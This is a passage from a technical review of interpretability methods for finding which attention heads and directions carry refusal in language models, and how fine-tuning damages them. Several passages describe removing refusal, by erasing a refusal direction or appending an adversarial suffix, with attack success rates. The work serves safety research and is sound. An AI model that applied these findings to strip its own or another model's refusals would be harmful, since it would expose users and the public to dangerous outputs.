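The outputs of those heads changed more than their ranking did. Jiang and colleagues added up the average outputs of the ten heads for a task to get its function vector, then compared it with the original model's. The similarity generally fell and recovered with the task score. For HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likely ending of a passage, the fit between similarity and score had an $R^2$ of 0.87. The distance between the old and new weights tracked performance much less closely.

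Jiang and colleagues then tested whether the vectors had a causal role. Adding the original model's HellaSwag vector to the fine-tuned model raised its score by 7.3 points on average. Subtracting the vector of the newly trained task raised it from 39.5 to 49.1 in one case. They conclude that the new functions overshadow the old one rather than overwrite it, so the prompt no longer activates the right function. The interventions support this, though the 7.3-point gain is probably somewhat inflated because the researchers tried five layers and reported the best. If refusal is lost in the same way, restoring a few activations could bring it back, but none of these tests involved refusal.

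The training method that they built on this result adds two penalties to the ordinary loss. With $\mathcal{S}$ for the ten selected heads, the first penalty is

$$\ell_{FV} = \sum_{(l,j)\in\mathcal{S}} \big\lVert a^{\text{before}}_{l,j}(x) - a_{l,j}(x) \big\rVert^2$$

which keeps each selected head's output at the last token of a training prompt close to its value before the current task. The second penalty, $\ell_{KL}$, is the KL divergence between the predictions of the model in training and those of the earlier model with the task's function vector added at layer 9. The model can then learn the new task by making use of a function it already has. The full loss is $\ell_{LM} + \ell_{FV} + 0.08\,\ell_{KL}$, where $\ell_{LM}$ is the usual loss on the wanted answers.

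On Llama2-7b-chat, across four existing training methods and four task sequences, the penalties raised the average score on general tests by 5.4 points without worked examples and by 17.5 points with them. The effect was largest after five sentiment-classification tasks, where plain LoRA training reduced the score with worked examples from 54.4 to 27.7, while training with the penalties left it at 53.2. The method sometimes made the new tasks harder to learn, lowering the score on them by 8.8 points in the worst case. For Mistral-7B, the general score without examples fell in three settings.

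Jiang and colleagues also compared their method with averaging the original and final weights. Their method did better in eight of nine comparisons on general tests, both with and without worked examples, while averaging did better slightly more often on the trained tasks. To protect refusal, a developer would have to select refusal heads instead. They would also have to apply the penalty on harmful prompts, because keeping a head's output steady on summarisation prompts does not guarantee that it will stay steady on a request for a weapon.

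### The first patches between models

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) introduced cross-model patching to explain why fine-tuning Llama-7B on arithmetic also made it better at keeping track of objects. The prompts listed the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q, ...") and ended with an incomplete sentence such as "Box F contains the". Guessing among the seven objects would give 14% accuracy. The original model reached 66%, and two models fine-tuned on arithmetic, one with LoRA and one with full fine-tuning, each reached 82%.

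They first looked for the heads that do this in the original model. They used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what one component passes to another, and found 72 heads in four groups. The first group reads the structure of the list, the second identifies the position of the right object, and the third carries this position to the end of the prompt. The last group, which they call the Value Fetcher heads, uses the position to attend to the object and copy its name.

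The same 72 heads accounted for most of the fine-tuned models' performance. When Prakash and colleagues replaced the outputs of all the other heads with averages, the 72 heads scored 66% in the original model and 72 to 73% in the two fine-tuned ones. Random groups of the same size scored about zero. When they repeated the search in the fine-tuned models, they found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original 72. The added heads had the same functions as the old ones.

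Prakash and colleagues then patched head outputs from each fine-tuned model into the original, in the same direction as the transfer map but a whole group of heads at a time. Patching only the Value Fetcher heads raised the original model's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned one. Patching the heads that carry the position also raised accuracy substantially. They conclude that fine-tuning improved an existing mechanism rather than building a new one.

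This is good evidence for one task in one family of models, but it concerns an ability that improved, and the loss of refusal may work differently. The paper suggests in its ethics statement that developers who train the original model responsibly can greatly reduce the risk of fine-tuning introducing dangerous behaviour. That claim goes well beyond the experiment. Earlier safety training did not protect the chat models that Qi and colleagues fine-tuned, and fine-tuning could just as well strengthen a mechanism that produces harmful answers.

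The experiment also doesn't show how fine-tuning changed the Value Fetcher heads. They come last in the circuit, so their outputs already include any improvement in the earlier groups. Prakash and colleagues suspect that both the added heads and better encoding in the shared ones contributed, but the patch cannot separate the two effects.

### Did the head change, or only its input?

Copying a head's output from one model to another carries over the effects of both its weights and its input. A bright cell may therefore mark a head whose weights fine-tuning changed, or an unchanged head that passes on damage from earlier layers.

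To separate these cases, we can write the head's output as $a(w, u)$, where $w$ stands for its weights and $u$ for its input at all token positions. Each can come from the original model or the fine-tuned one, which gives four possible outputs to insert into the original model.

| | Original input $u_O$ | Fine-tuned input $u_F$ |
|---|---|---|
| **Original weights** $w_O$ | No change | Effect of the new input alone |
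| **Fine-tuned weights** $w_F$ | Effect of the new weights alone | Ordinary transfer patch |

If $y(w,u)$ is the original model's margin with the output $a(w,u)$ inserted, the ordinary transfer effect splits into three parts:

$$\underbrace{y(w_O,u_O) - y(w_F,u_F)}_{\text{transfer effect}} = \underbrace{y(w_O,u_O) - y(w_F,u_O)}_{\text{weights}} + \underbrace{y(w_O,u_O) - y(w_O,u_F)}_{\text{input}} + \text{interaction}$$

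The interaction is whatever remains when the weights and the input do something together that neither does alone.

In the invented example, transferring head B lowers the margin from +4 to 0. If inserting $a(w_F,u_O)$ also gives 0 and inserting $a(w_O,u_F)$ leaves the margin at +4, the whole effect comes from B's weights. If the two results are swapped, B only passes on earlier damage. If the margins are +3 and +2 respectively, the weights account for a drop of 1, the input for 2 and their interaction for the remaining 1.

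The researcher records the stream that enters the layer in each model and feeds both recordings through both versions of the head. The calculation needs no further training, but it adds two patched runs per head and prompt. For 784 heads and 50 prompts, the total rises from 39,200 runs to 117,600. The same decomposition works for restoration, with the fine-tuned model as the recipient.

In two cases, it is clear in advance whether a bright cell comes from changed weights or a changed input. If LoRA trained only the MLP matrices, no head has new weights, so every bright cell comes from a changed input. If fine-tuning left the token embeddings unchanged, the heads in the first layer receive the same input in both models, so every bright cell in that layer comes from changed weights.

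Two preprints have measured parts of this decomposition, though neither studied the loss of refusal. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared original and instruction-tuned Llama models on tasks such as answering entirely in capital letters. They copied either a component's output or its weights from the tuned model into the original. Copying the weights leaves all the earlier layers unchanged, so it measures the effect of the new weights on the old input. For the output measure, they used the cosine similarity between the residual stream and a direction linked to the instruction.

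On the capital-letters task, the top components found by output patching were mostly heads in the middle layers, while those found by weight patching were mostly individual MLP neurons in early layers. The two sets overlapped little. Removing a few of the heads found by output patching badly damaged performance, but restoring only those heads in the original model recovered little of it. Sun and colleagues infer that the heads mostly collect and route a signal that earlier neurons produce. They traced which neurons supply the top 20 heads, and weight patching had also found about half of those neurons on this task. The average over six tasks was 35%.

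A heatmap of heads alone would have had its brightest cells in the middle layers and left out the neurons. Those heads may still be good places to make a repair, but they may not reliably indicate which weights fine-tuning changed.

Weight patching also has a gradient shortcut, which works like attribution patching but uses the changes in the weights. For Llama-3.1-8B, it cut the time for all heads from about 18 minutes to under 5 seconds, and for all neurons from more than five days to about 5 seconds. The shortcut found only about two thirds of the true top 20 heads, so Sun and colleagues use it mainly to choose candidates for exact patching.

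Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, measured all four combinations, but for blocks of layers instead of single heads. Each combination joined the early layers of one model to the late layers of the same or the other model, usually at about 60% of the depth. The output measure was the logit of the fine-tuned model's preferred token minus the logit of the original model's preferred token, at the first point where their answers diverge. Across five pairs of original and instruction-tuned models, replacing the original late layers with the fine-tuned ones raised this measure by 0.76 when the early layers were original and by 2.44 when they were fine-tuned. Most of the late layers' effect therefore depended on changes earlier in the network.

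In OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on mathematics, the effect of the late layers barely depended on whether the early layers were also fine-tuned. On mathematical prompts, the fine-tuned late layers raised the measure by 3.43 when they followed the original early layers and by 3.28 when they followed the fine-tuned ones. Large changes to the late layers can therefore work well even when the input from the early layers is unchanged.

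The pattern can't be predicted from the trained answers alone. Zhou trained pairs of LoRA models on identical answers. One model in each pair saw requests in ordinary language ("answer in JSON"), and the other saw made-up codes. Using the codes increased the interaction by 5.6 logits for Qwen3-4B and by 4.2 for Llama-3.1-8B. The size of the increase varied a lot between training runs, but the interaction increased in all six. A head map therefore needs to measure more than the effect of the new weights, because the interaction may be larger.

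### When outputs are interchangeable

Cross-model patching also requires the two models to use the same internal coordinates. Suppose one network represents harm along the first axis of the residual stream and another along the second, and all later components in each network read the axis that network uses. Both might refuse equally well. But if a researcher patched a head's output from one into the other, the later layers would misinterpret the harm signal, and the patched margin would not be evidence about either model's refusals.

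Two networks trained from different random starting points would generally use different coordinates in the residual stream. A fine-tuned model starts from the original's weights, so its coordinates are less likely to change. Compatibility is especially plausible with LoRA, which keeps the original weights and adds low-rank updates, though updates across many layers can still change the stream considerably. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so checking compatibility matters more in that case.

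The available evidence is encouraging. Prakash and colleagues got the full improvement by patching from both their LoRA model and their fully fine-tuned one, and remarked that this compatibility was not guaranteed. Zhou tested it more directly by looking for the rotation $Q$ that best aligns the two models' residual streams, centred at zero:

$$Q^{*} = \arg\min_{Q^{\top}Q = I} \sum_{x} \lVert Q\,h_F(x) - h_O(x) \rVert^2$$

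He fitted the rotation on half of the prompts, then applied it while repeating the patching on the other half. If the coordinates had rotated, this should have changed the result substantially. The average interaction over the five pairs was 1.609 without alignment and 1.615 with it. These were fully trained instruction models, which is reassuring for smaller fine-tunes. Still, a single rotation can miss some mismatches, such as one that affects only harmful prompts.

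A researcher should also read some of a patched model's answers. When Loos and Eberle restored the original keys and values throughout the answer in models fine-tuned for semantic parsing, 17 to 41% of the answers fell into repetition loops, which a margin for the first token could miss. They also found that habits such as answering in German depended less on the fine-tuned keys and values after full fine-tuning or with higher learning rates. So even where the coordinates match, a map from a LoRA model may not apply to a fully fine-tuned one.

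Where the patch is applied also matters. If $z$ is the head's output before the projection $W$, the fine-tuned head adds $W_F z_F$ to the residual stream. Haseeb and Tahir patch this whole contribution, including the LoRA change to $W$. Other experiments patch $z$ alone. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) does so within a single model, where the choice makes no difference because the donor and recipient have the same projection. Between two models, patching $z$ alone would make the original model add $W_O z_F$, and the heatmap would not show any damage in the projection.

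In Qwen2.5-7B, seven heads share each set of keys and values, which limits what one heatmap cell can show about a single head. Researchers can still change where one head attends. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), which studies a vision-language model, patches one head's attention without altering the keys it shares with three other heads. But if fine-tuning changes a shared value matrix in Qwen2.5-7B, all seven heads that use it may change together, so seven bright cells can have a single cause.

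This matters most when editing the weights. A developer who restores the original key or value weights for the head in one bright cell also changes the other six heads in its group. Sun and colleagues avoid this by moving only the query weights and the output projection, which are separate for each head. Their scores therefore leave out whatever fine-tuning did to the keys and values. This omission can be large. Jiang and colleagues, for example, applied LoRA only to the query and value matrices.

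## How can a map show whether an effect is concentrated or spread out?

Each cell of a heatmap shows the effect of patching a single head. A repair usually changes several heads at once, and their joint effect may be much smaller or much larger than the sum of their individual effects. So neither a few bright cells nor a dim map proves whether the damage is concentrated or spread out.

Two toy circuits show why. In both, fine-tuning damages only heads A and B and lowers the refusal margin from +4 to −2. In the redundant circuit, one healthy head is enough for a refusal. Restoring either head alone brings the margin back to +4, so each cell shows 100% and the two sum to 200%. In the dependent circuit, refusal needs both heads. Restoring one has no effect while the other is still damaged, so the map is blank, but restoring both brings the margin back to +4. The table adds a circuit in which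 each head contributes half of the margin.

| Circuit | Restore A | Restore B | Sum of cells | Restore both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 100% | 100% | 200% | 100% | −100% |
| Dependent | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | +100% |
| Additive | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The interaction is the joint score minus the sum of the two single scores. A reader can safely add up the cells only when the interaction is close to zero.

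Conversely, when damaged outputs are copied into the original model, one damaged head changes nothing in the redundant circuit but destroys the refusal in the dependent one. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) used this difference to sort the connections between components in GPT-2 small. They classed connections that showed up only with breaking patches as dependent, those that showed up only with restoring patches as redundant, and those that showed up with both as additive. They then tested each kind of group by removing one or two connections. In dependent groups, removing one did about as much damage as removing two. In redundant groups, removing one had little effect, and in additive groups, removing two did much more damage than removing one. The redundant connections came almost entirely from components with the same function,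 as one would expect of backups.

The sorting only works if the two searches keep similar numbers of connections. Otherwise, additive connections end up in the wrong class. The share of each kind also depended heavily on the search method, so the experiment doesn't show how common redundancy is. Testing every pair of heads would be more conclusive, but Qwen2.5-7B has 306,936 pairs. With 50 prompts and 20 runs a second, the test would take almost nine days, and it would still miss any group of three heads that only work together.

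One bright cell can also reflect damage spread across many components. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in a later MLP combines the two words. If the recipient prompt consists of random words, restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", because its donor value already includes the information the head copied. Restoring one late head might likewise close 90% of the gap even if fine-tuning had slightly changed hundreds of earlier components.

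### Patching the top heads together

A more direct test is to rank the heads by their cells, patch the top $k$ together, and plot the result against $k$. For a group of heads $S$, the joint restoration score over prompts $x_i$ is

$$R(S) = \frac{\sum_i \big[m_F\big(x_i \mid a_h := a_h^{O}(x_i)\ \text{for all } h \in S\big) - m_F(x_i)\big]}{\sum_i \big[m_O(x_i) - m_F(x_i)\big]}$$

If 8 of 784 heads close 80% of the gap, the effect is concentrated, at least for the purpose of repair. If 8 heads close only 5% and it takes 400 to close half, the effect is spread out. There is no fixed boundary, but Heimersheim and Nanda suggest weighing the size of the group against how much it recovers. They find 80% recovery with 1% of the components more impressive than 90% with 10%.

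If 40% of the gap is still open at the right-hand end of the curve, where all 784 heads are patched, that part depends on the MLPs or other weights outside the heads. If patching all the heads closes the gap, changes to the MLPs may still contribute to it, because the original heads' outputs also reflect what the original MLPs computed in earlier layers.

Joint effects can exceed the sum of single ones. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda restored 3, 5 or 10 neighbouring MLP layers together while the model recalled facts. The peak effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the single-layer effects. They suggest that the layers may do something jointly that none does alone, or that patching a whole block stops corrupted information from flowing through it. In either case, the result measures the effect of the block and is weak evidence about any one layer in it.

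Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, works through a full example with attention heads, although the behaviour is not related to safety. The model is Pythia-1B, a small open research model with 128 heads. Each prompt contains eight worked examples, such as "barks, fetches sticks: dog", followed by a new description to label. When all eight examples are labelled "cat", the model never labels a dog correctly, compared with 56% of the time when the labels are balanced. Liu copied head outputs from the balanced run into the all-"cat" run and measured how much this closed the gap in the probability of "dog".

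| Heads patched together | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% |
| 2 | 39.1% |
| 4 | 87.6% |
| 8 | 129.8% |

The effect in this map is concentrated in four heads, 3% of the total, which together close most of the gap, although the brightest cell shows only 16.7%. Since no head closes more than that alone, the four cells can sum to at most 66.8%. Patching the four heads jointly closes more, so they must partly depend on each other, like A and B in the dependent circuit.

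Patching eight heads makes "dog" more probable than in the balanced run because the selection includes only heads that push towards "dog". If the patches apply at the last token, as in Liu's layer experiments, patching all 128 heads would reproduce the balanced run and give exactly 100%, so some of the other 120 heads must push away from "dog". Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a group can seem to explain everything when it contains half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones, and they regard the problem as unsolved.

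Liu also set the outputs of some of these heads to zero in the misled run. The probability of "dog" stayed near zero, and accuracy with balanced labels fell. Liu concludes that the heads are sufficient to restore the right answer but not necessary for the wrong one, because the misleading labels can also act through other heads. The evidence that they are not necessary for the wrong answer is weaker. Liu describes the removed heads in the results section as those with the largest direct contribution to the logits, but in the discussion as the four heads from the joint patch, which is a different group. Zeroing a head also removes any contribution it made to the right answer. Copying the misled outputs into the balanced run would test more cleanly whether the right answer depends on these heads.

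### Is the top group better than chance?

A joint score needs a comparison because patching any group of heads may close part of the gap. A suitable comparison is a matched random set, which is drawn at random but has the same number of heads in each layer as the selected group. Matching by layer matters in Pythia-1B because heads in layer 7 had on average 5.2 times the recovery of heads in other layers. Without matching, four heads that include one from layer 7 would probably score higher than most random groups, even if it didn't matter which layer 7 head was chosen.

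Liu's four heads come from layer 7, layer 8 and, in two cases, layer 10. With eight heads per layer, only 1,792 groups have the same number of heads from each of these layers, so a researcher could test them all. For larger groups, a random sample is enough. A selected group would beat all of 99 matched random sets by chance about 1% of the time. Liu did not make this comparison for heads, but did patch all 560 combinations of three layers. The average combination closed 18% of the gap, and the chosen one closed 113.5%, the second-highest score.

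The prompts used for ranking should also differ from those used for testing. Suppose that none of the 784 heads has any effect, but each cell has a random error of about 0.1 logits. If the errors are independent, the ten brightest cells will average about 0.26 logits, and their sum of 2.6 will look like a substantial effect. On new prompts, the sum would be around zero. Choosing the top heads selects for positive errors as well as real effects, so testing them on the same prompts overstates their combined effect.

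Liu tested the three chosen layers on example orders that had not been used to select them, and the layers closed 95 to 104% of the gap. The result is encouraging, but the test was not very demanding because only the order of the eight examples changed. For refusal, a stronger test would be to rank the heads on requests about, say, fraud and weapons, then test them on requests about poisons.

Error bars show how much the score depends on which prompts were used. The usual method is the bootstrap, which resamples the prompts with repeats allowed and recomputes the score, several thousand times. For the three layers, Liu's estimate of 98.4% has a 95% interval from 84% to 112%. Liu resampled whole example orders instead of single questions, because questions that share an order are not independent. Ten paraphrases of one harmful request should likewise be resampled as a group. Liu gives neither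 an interval nor a held-out test for the head scores, so the 87.6% for the heads is less certain than the 98.4% for the layers.

Some papers call a head important if its effect is more than two standard deviations from the average across heads, as Zhang and Nanda do to avoid judging plots by eye. This threshold measures how much a head differs from the others, not how certain its value is. In a map of 784 normally distributed values, about 36 would pass by chance. If every head contributed equally to the damage, none would pass, however large the total.

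### When other components take over

Removing a head can have little effect even when the head contributed a lot to the output, because later components can compensate. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed directly to the model's preferred answer. In their examples, an attention layer slightly further on contributed more, which offset part of what was lost. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, would have been an obvious explanation, but the model was trained without it.

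Heimersheim and Nanda put the typical compensation in that study at about 70%. If a head contributes 2.0 to the refusal margin and later components replace 1.4 of it when the head is removed, the head's cell shows only 0.6. A map made by removing heads can therefore show only weak effects even when one head contributes most of the refusal margin in an ordinary run.

A model can compensate for a lost contribution without a spare head if components that normally suppress the answer suppress it less. In the Chinchilla model, late MLP layers tended to suppress the preferred answer, but did so less when the attention layer before them contributed less. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes something similar for single heads in GPT-2 small. After the researchers removed three heads that copy the right name into the answer, two heads that normally suppress this name accounted for 39% of the recovery.

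Some of this correction happens even without an intervention. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026, preprint) found that in five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, each layer partly reverses what the previous one added to the residual stream. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2, so for contributions of equal length, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. The correction also grows when the previous layer contributes more. If this holds for single heads, the next layer may undo part of any patch, by an amount that differs between layers. However, the preprint measures whole layers on general text and does not study safety.

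For refusal, the most direct evidence of hidden backups concerns features instead of heads. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B and the smaller Gemma-2-2B, both trained to follow instructions, using sparse autoencoders, which break the residual stream down into many directions, only a few of which are active at a time. Of the 110 features linked to refusal in Llama, 77 were inactive on the harmful prompts. Some of these became active once other features were suppressed and then helped to keep the refusal in place. Suppressing the same number of randomly chosen active features almost never affected refusals in either model, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation.

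The meaning of the dormant features is less clear. In Llama, those that became active did so mostly at the marker that opens the text, and many have automatic descriptions about punctuation or program code. The finding still matters for head maps because, if heads behave the same way, a backup head would have a blank cell, and removing it alone would seem to confirm that it does nothing. Fine-tuning could also damage several backup heads without visibly reducing refusals, until further training damaged the main heads as well.

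### Which value replaces the head's output

The choice of replacement value affects which heads look important. Researchers may set a head's output to zero, replace it with its average over many prompts, or use the value from one donor run. In an invented example, head P adds 6.0 to the refusal margin on harmful prompts and 5.0 on harmless ones, while head Q adds 1.5 and −1.5. The cells show how far the margin falls on a harmful prompt.

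| Replacement | Head P | Head Q |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| Average over equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Donor value from a harmless prompt | 1.0 | 3.0 |

P mostly adds a constant and Q responds much more to harm, but using zero as the replacement makes P look four times as important as Q. Using the average instead removes the constant, but the result then depends on the mix of prompts. If nearly all the prompts were harmful, both cells would be close to zero.

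Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer donor values from a matched prompt, partly because these tend to keep the model closer to its normal operation. A zero output has no special meaning for most heads, and later layers may never have received one in training. However, McGrath and colleagues found that the effect varied a lot between donor prompts, so they averaged over 15. In Liu's layer experiment, an averaged donor closed 108.1% of the gap and a matched one closed 98.4%.

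The same problem arises when researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to its token embeddings. Zhang and Nanda compared this method with swapping in another name, and the two methods identified different sets of heads in GPT-2 small. With ordinary prompts, the heads that copy the right name had an average attention weight of 0.58 on it. With noise, they attended almost equally to both names, so the noise disturbed the mechanism as well as removing information.

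*Attributing and Exploiting Safety Vectors* reports that about 30% of heads were involved in safety behaviour, and that two choices of replacement value selected largely different heads. A count of a model's safety heads is therefore incomplete without the replacement value used.

### What the map measures, and where

The output measure can make the same effect look concentrated or spread out. Suppose six heads each add 1 to the refusal margin when restored, and the fine-tuned model starts at −5.5. If we measure the margin, the map shows six equal cells and the joint curve is a straight line. If we measure whether a judge sees a refusal in the text, all six cells are blank, because no single head brings the margin above zero. The joint curve stays at zero for five heads and jumps to 100% at the sixth, making that head look decisive. For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous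 measures for finding components and consider yes-or-no measures better suited to confirming a result.

Probabilities are continuous but can hide heads that work against the behaviour. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the right name had a probability of only 0.03 before the patch, so no patch could lower it by more than that, and they missed a head that they could detect with logit differences. The same problem could easily occur in a fine-tuned model that has almost stopped refusing. If the probability of a refusal is 1%, a head that fine-tuning has turned against refusal can lower it by at most one percentage point, although its effect on the margin may be large.

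The refusal margin avoids this, but it covers only the first token. In Liu's experiments with the labels "very positive" and "very negative", three models gave "very" a probability of 0.74 to 0.98 whichever label the examples favoured. Given "very", the probability of "positive" was 0.80 to 0.86 when the examples were all positive, and 0.05 to 0.17 when they were all negative. A measure of the first token would have detected the label format but not which label the model favoured. Similarly, an answer that opens with "I" may continue with "can't help with that" or with instructions.

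Comparing the likelihoods of a whole refusal and a whole harmful answer takes the later words into account, but the result depends on which two answers the researcher wrote. Averaging over a long answer also dilutes a change in the decision to refuse. If a head changes the log-probability of the first token by 3 and doesn't affect the other 49, the average per token changes by only 0.06.

Measuring along an internal direction, such as the one Haseeb and Tahir use for misaligned answers, gives a continuous value for long answers, but a head may move the residual stream in that direction without changing what the model writes. If the researcher takes this measurement after layer 16 while the model processes a fixed text, the map's rows for later layers will be blank because heads in those layers can't affect the measurement, even if they strongly affect the answer.

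Having a judge score the model's text comes closest to measuring the harm itself, but the result depends on the judge. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues decided against matching stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", because no list covers every refusal. They also found that a standard safety classifier could rate incoherent text as safe. In emergent misalignment, a judge's score can conflict with a multiple-choice score for the same behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several measures, which takes little extra work once the patched runs exist, and treating agreement between them as stronger evidence than any single measure.

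The heads that a map shows also depend on which token differs between the paired prompts. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second mention of a name in GPT-2 small's sentences, they found at most one of the three heads that copy the right name into the answer. When they changed the names in the first half of the sentence instead, almost every method found all three. Pairs of requests that differ in the object ("bomb" or "cake") may therefore reveal different heads from pairs that differ in the stated purpose. Some behaviours also depend on a few pivotal tokens in the prompt, and a map of only the last position can miss their effects.

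## Which heads carry refusal before any fine-tuning?

A map of the damage is hard to interpret without a map of the original model. Suppose restoring one head closes 20% of the gap between the two models. If that head supported refusal in the original model, fine-tuning has probably weakened that support. If the head had no effect on refusal there, it may now be working against refusal for the first time, as head D did in the earlier example. The original model also limits what a damage map can plausibly show. Losing a single head is enough to explain the failure if the original model depended on that head for refusal, but not if it spread refusal over hundreds of heads.

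### Early patching experiments on Llama-2

In 2023, two researchers used activation patching to look for refusal heads in Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat, which has 32 layers of 32 heads. Their preliminary forum post is now mainly of historical interest. They used 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests with matching wording, such as "Tell me how to make a bomb" and "Tell me how to make a pie". They copied activations from the harmful runs into the harmless ones and measured the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure", a simple version of the refusal margin.

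The first experiment patched the whole residual stream, one layer and one token position at a time. As expected, patching had a strong effect in early layers at the object, where it essentially turns "pie" into "bomb", and in late layers at the last token, where it sets the answer directly. It also had an unexpected effect in layers 5 to 15 at a bracket in the marker that closes the user's message, a few tokens before the answer begins. A patch there in layer 9 carried over the harmfulness of the bomb request but not its object, so the model refused to explain how to make a pie and described pies as harmful or illegal.

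At this position, most of the effect came from the heads in layers 5 to 10. Six of these 192 heads scored above the researchers' threshold, which was only 0.5% of the full effect. Patching all six did not produce a clear refusal. The model offered to help with the pie, warned against illegal ingredients and then began a recipe. When the researchers doubled the six outputs, the model declined explicitly, though it still added some general tips on pies. Later layers may never receive such large values in normal use, so the experiment is better evidence that these heads can push the model towards refusal than that they usually determine whether it refuses. Four heads appeared in the results for every prompt format the researchers tried, but all the harmful requests were about dangerous objects.

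### The refusal direction

The six heads' outputs differed between harmful and harmless prompts in similar directions, and adding the average difference to the residual stream made the model refuse harmless requests. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, extended this idea to 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They took the direction from the residual stream itself, as the difference between its average on harmful prompts and its average on harmless ones:

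$$r = \frac{1}{|P^{+}|}\sum_{x\in P^{+}} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|P^{-}|}\sum_{x\in P^{-}} h(x)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the stream at one layer and one token position after the user's instruction. They computed a candidate direction for every layer and every such position, then used separate prompts to choose the most effective one. Erasing the chosen direction from the stream sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, including a question about the health benefits of yoga. For the largest model in each family, erasing the direction changed scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics by at most 1.5 points, so general disruption of the model is unlikely to explain the drop in refusals.

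However, the result depends on the system prompt. With the direction erased, attacks on Llama-2 7B succeeded 79.9% of the time without a system prompt but only 22.6% with the default one. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, repeated the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where refusals of harmful requests fell from 68% to 20%. They also cite later work which found that a cone of several directions describes refusal better than a single direction, and that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. Arditi and Obeso's team acknowledge that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal.

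A direction in the residual stream does not belong to any particular head. To rank the heads, Arditi and colleagues project each head's output onto it:

$$d_{l,j}(x) = \hat{r}\cdot a_{l,j}(x)$$

where $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length 1. In Qwen 1.8B Chat, they selected the eight heads with the highest values on harmful requests, then added an adversarial suffix, a string that looks like nonsense but stops the model from refusing. The eight heads contributed much less along the direction, and their attention moved from the request to the suffix. Random suffixes of the same length had much less effect. This is one suffix in one small model, but it links a known failure of refusal to heads that the researchers had chosen beforehand.

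### Direct contribution and indirect effect

The projection measures only a head's direct contribution, whereas the indirect effect in a heatmap also includes the head's effect through later layers. Some papers use the term "indirect effect" more narrowly. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), for example, uses it only for influence that passes through other heads. The ranking by Arditi and colleagues also uses only harmful prompts, so a head could rank high even if it adds the same amount along the direction on every prompt, harmful or harmless.

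*How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026), a single-author preprint, describes an attention head that contributes little directly to refusal but has a detectable effect when patched. Frank tested Qwen3-8B, which has 1,152 heads, on politically sensitive questions about China paired with harmless controls. Head 17 of layer 17 ranked 149th by direct contribution to the refusal logits on 24 pairs and 292nd on 120 pairs. Frank then swapped activations between the paired prompts for ten candidate heads, and this head had the strongest effect when both directions were combined. Inserting its control activation into the sensitive run closed 1.1% of the gap between the runs, and the reverse swap closed 0.3%.

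These effects are tiny, though none of 10,000 randomised comparisons matched them. Disabling the head also reduced the direct contributions of five of the six later heads that Frank tested, so it seems to act mostly by triggering other heads. Only ten heads went through the exchange, so the other 1,142 may include stronger triggers.

A component with a large direct effect can also have a much smaller effect when patched. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) found this for the two components with the largest direct effects on Chinchilla's multiple-choice answers. A heatmap of direct effects can therefore miss a head that triggers refusal and highlight one that makes little difference.

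### Disabling one head at a time

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, tested whether refusal depends on particular heads by disabling them in Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7b-v1.5. A head with queries $Q$, keys $K$ and values $V$ computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the length of each query vector. If the researchers scale the head's query weights almost to zero, all the attention scores become nearly equal and the head attends uniformly to every position so far. Scaling the key weights does the same, because each score is a product of a query and a key. For example, a head that puts 90% of its attention on "bomb" in a 20-token prompt would now put 5% on every token. It still produces an output, but one that averages over the whole prompt. Scaling the value weights instead leaves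 the attention pattern unchanged and shrinks the output almost to zero.

To measure the effect, Zhou and colleagues defined the Safety Head Important Score, or Ships. For a harmful request $q$ and a head $h$, it is the KL divergence between the model's output probabilities before and after they disable the head:

$$\mathrm{Ships}(q,h) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(q;\theta)\,\big\|\,p(q;\theta\setminus h)\big)$$

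The argument for Ships is that a chat model refuses harmful requests in very similar ways, so a large change in its output probably moves it towards answering. But the score measures only the size of the change, not its direction. Suppose a model starts its answer with "Sorry" 98% of the time, "Unfortunately" 1% and "Sure" 1%. If disabling a head lowers "Sorry" to 50% and raises "Sure" to 49%, the score is 0.62. If "Unfortunately" rises to 49% instead, the score is also 0.62, although the model refuses just as often as before. Researchers can therefore use Ships to find candidate heads, but they still have to read what the model writes with those heads disabled.

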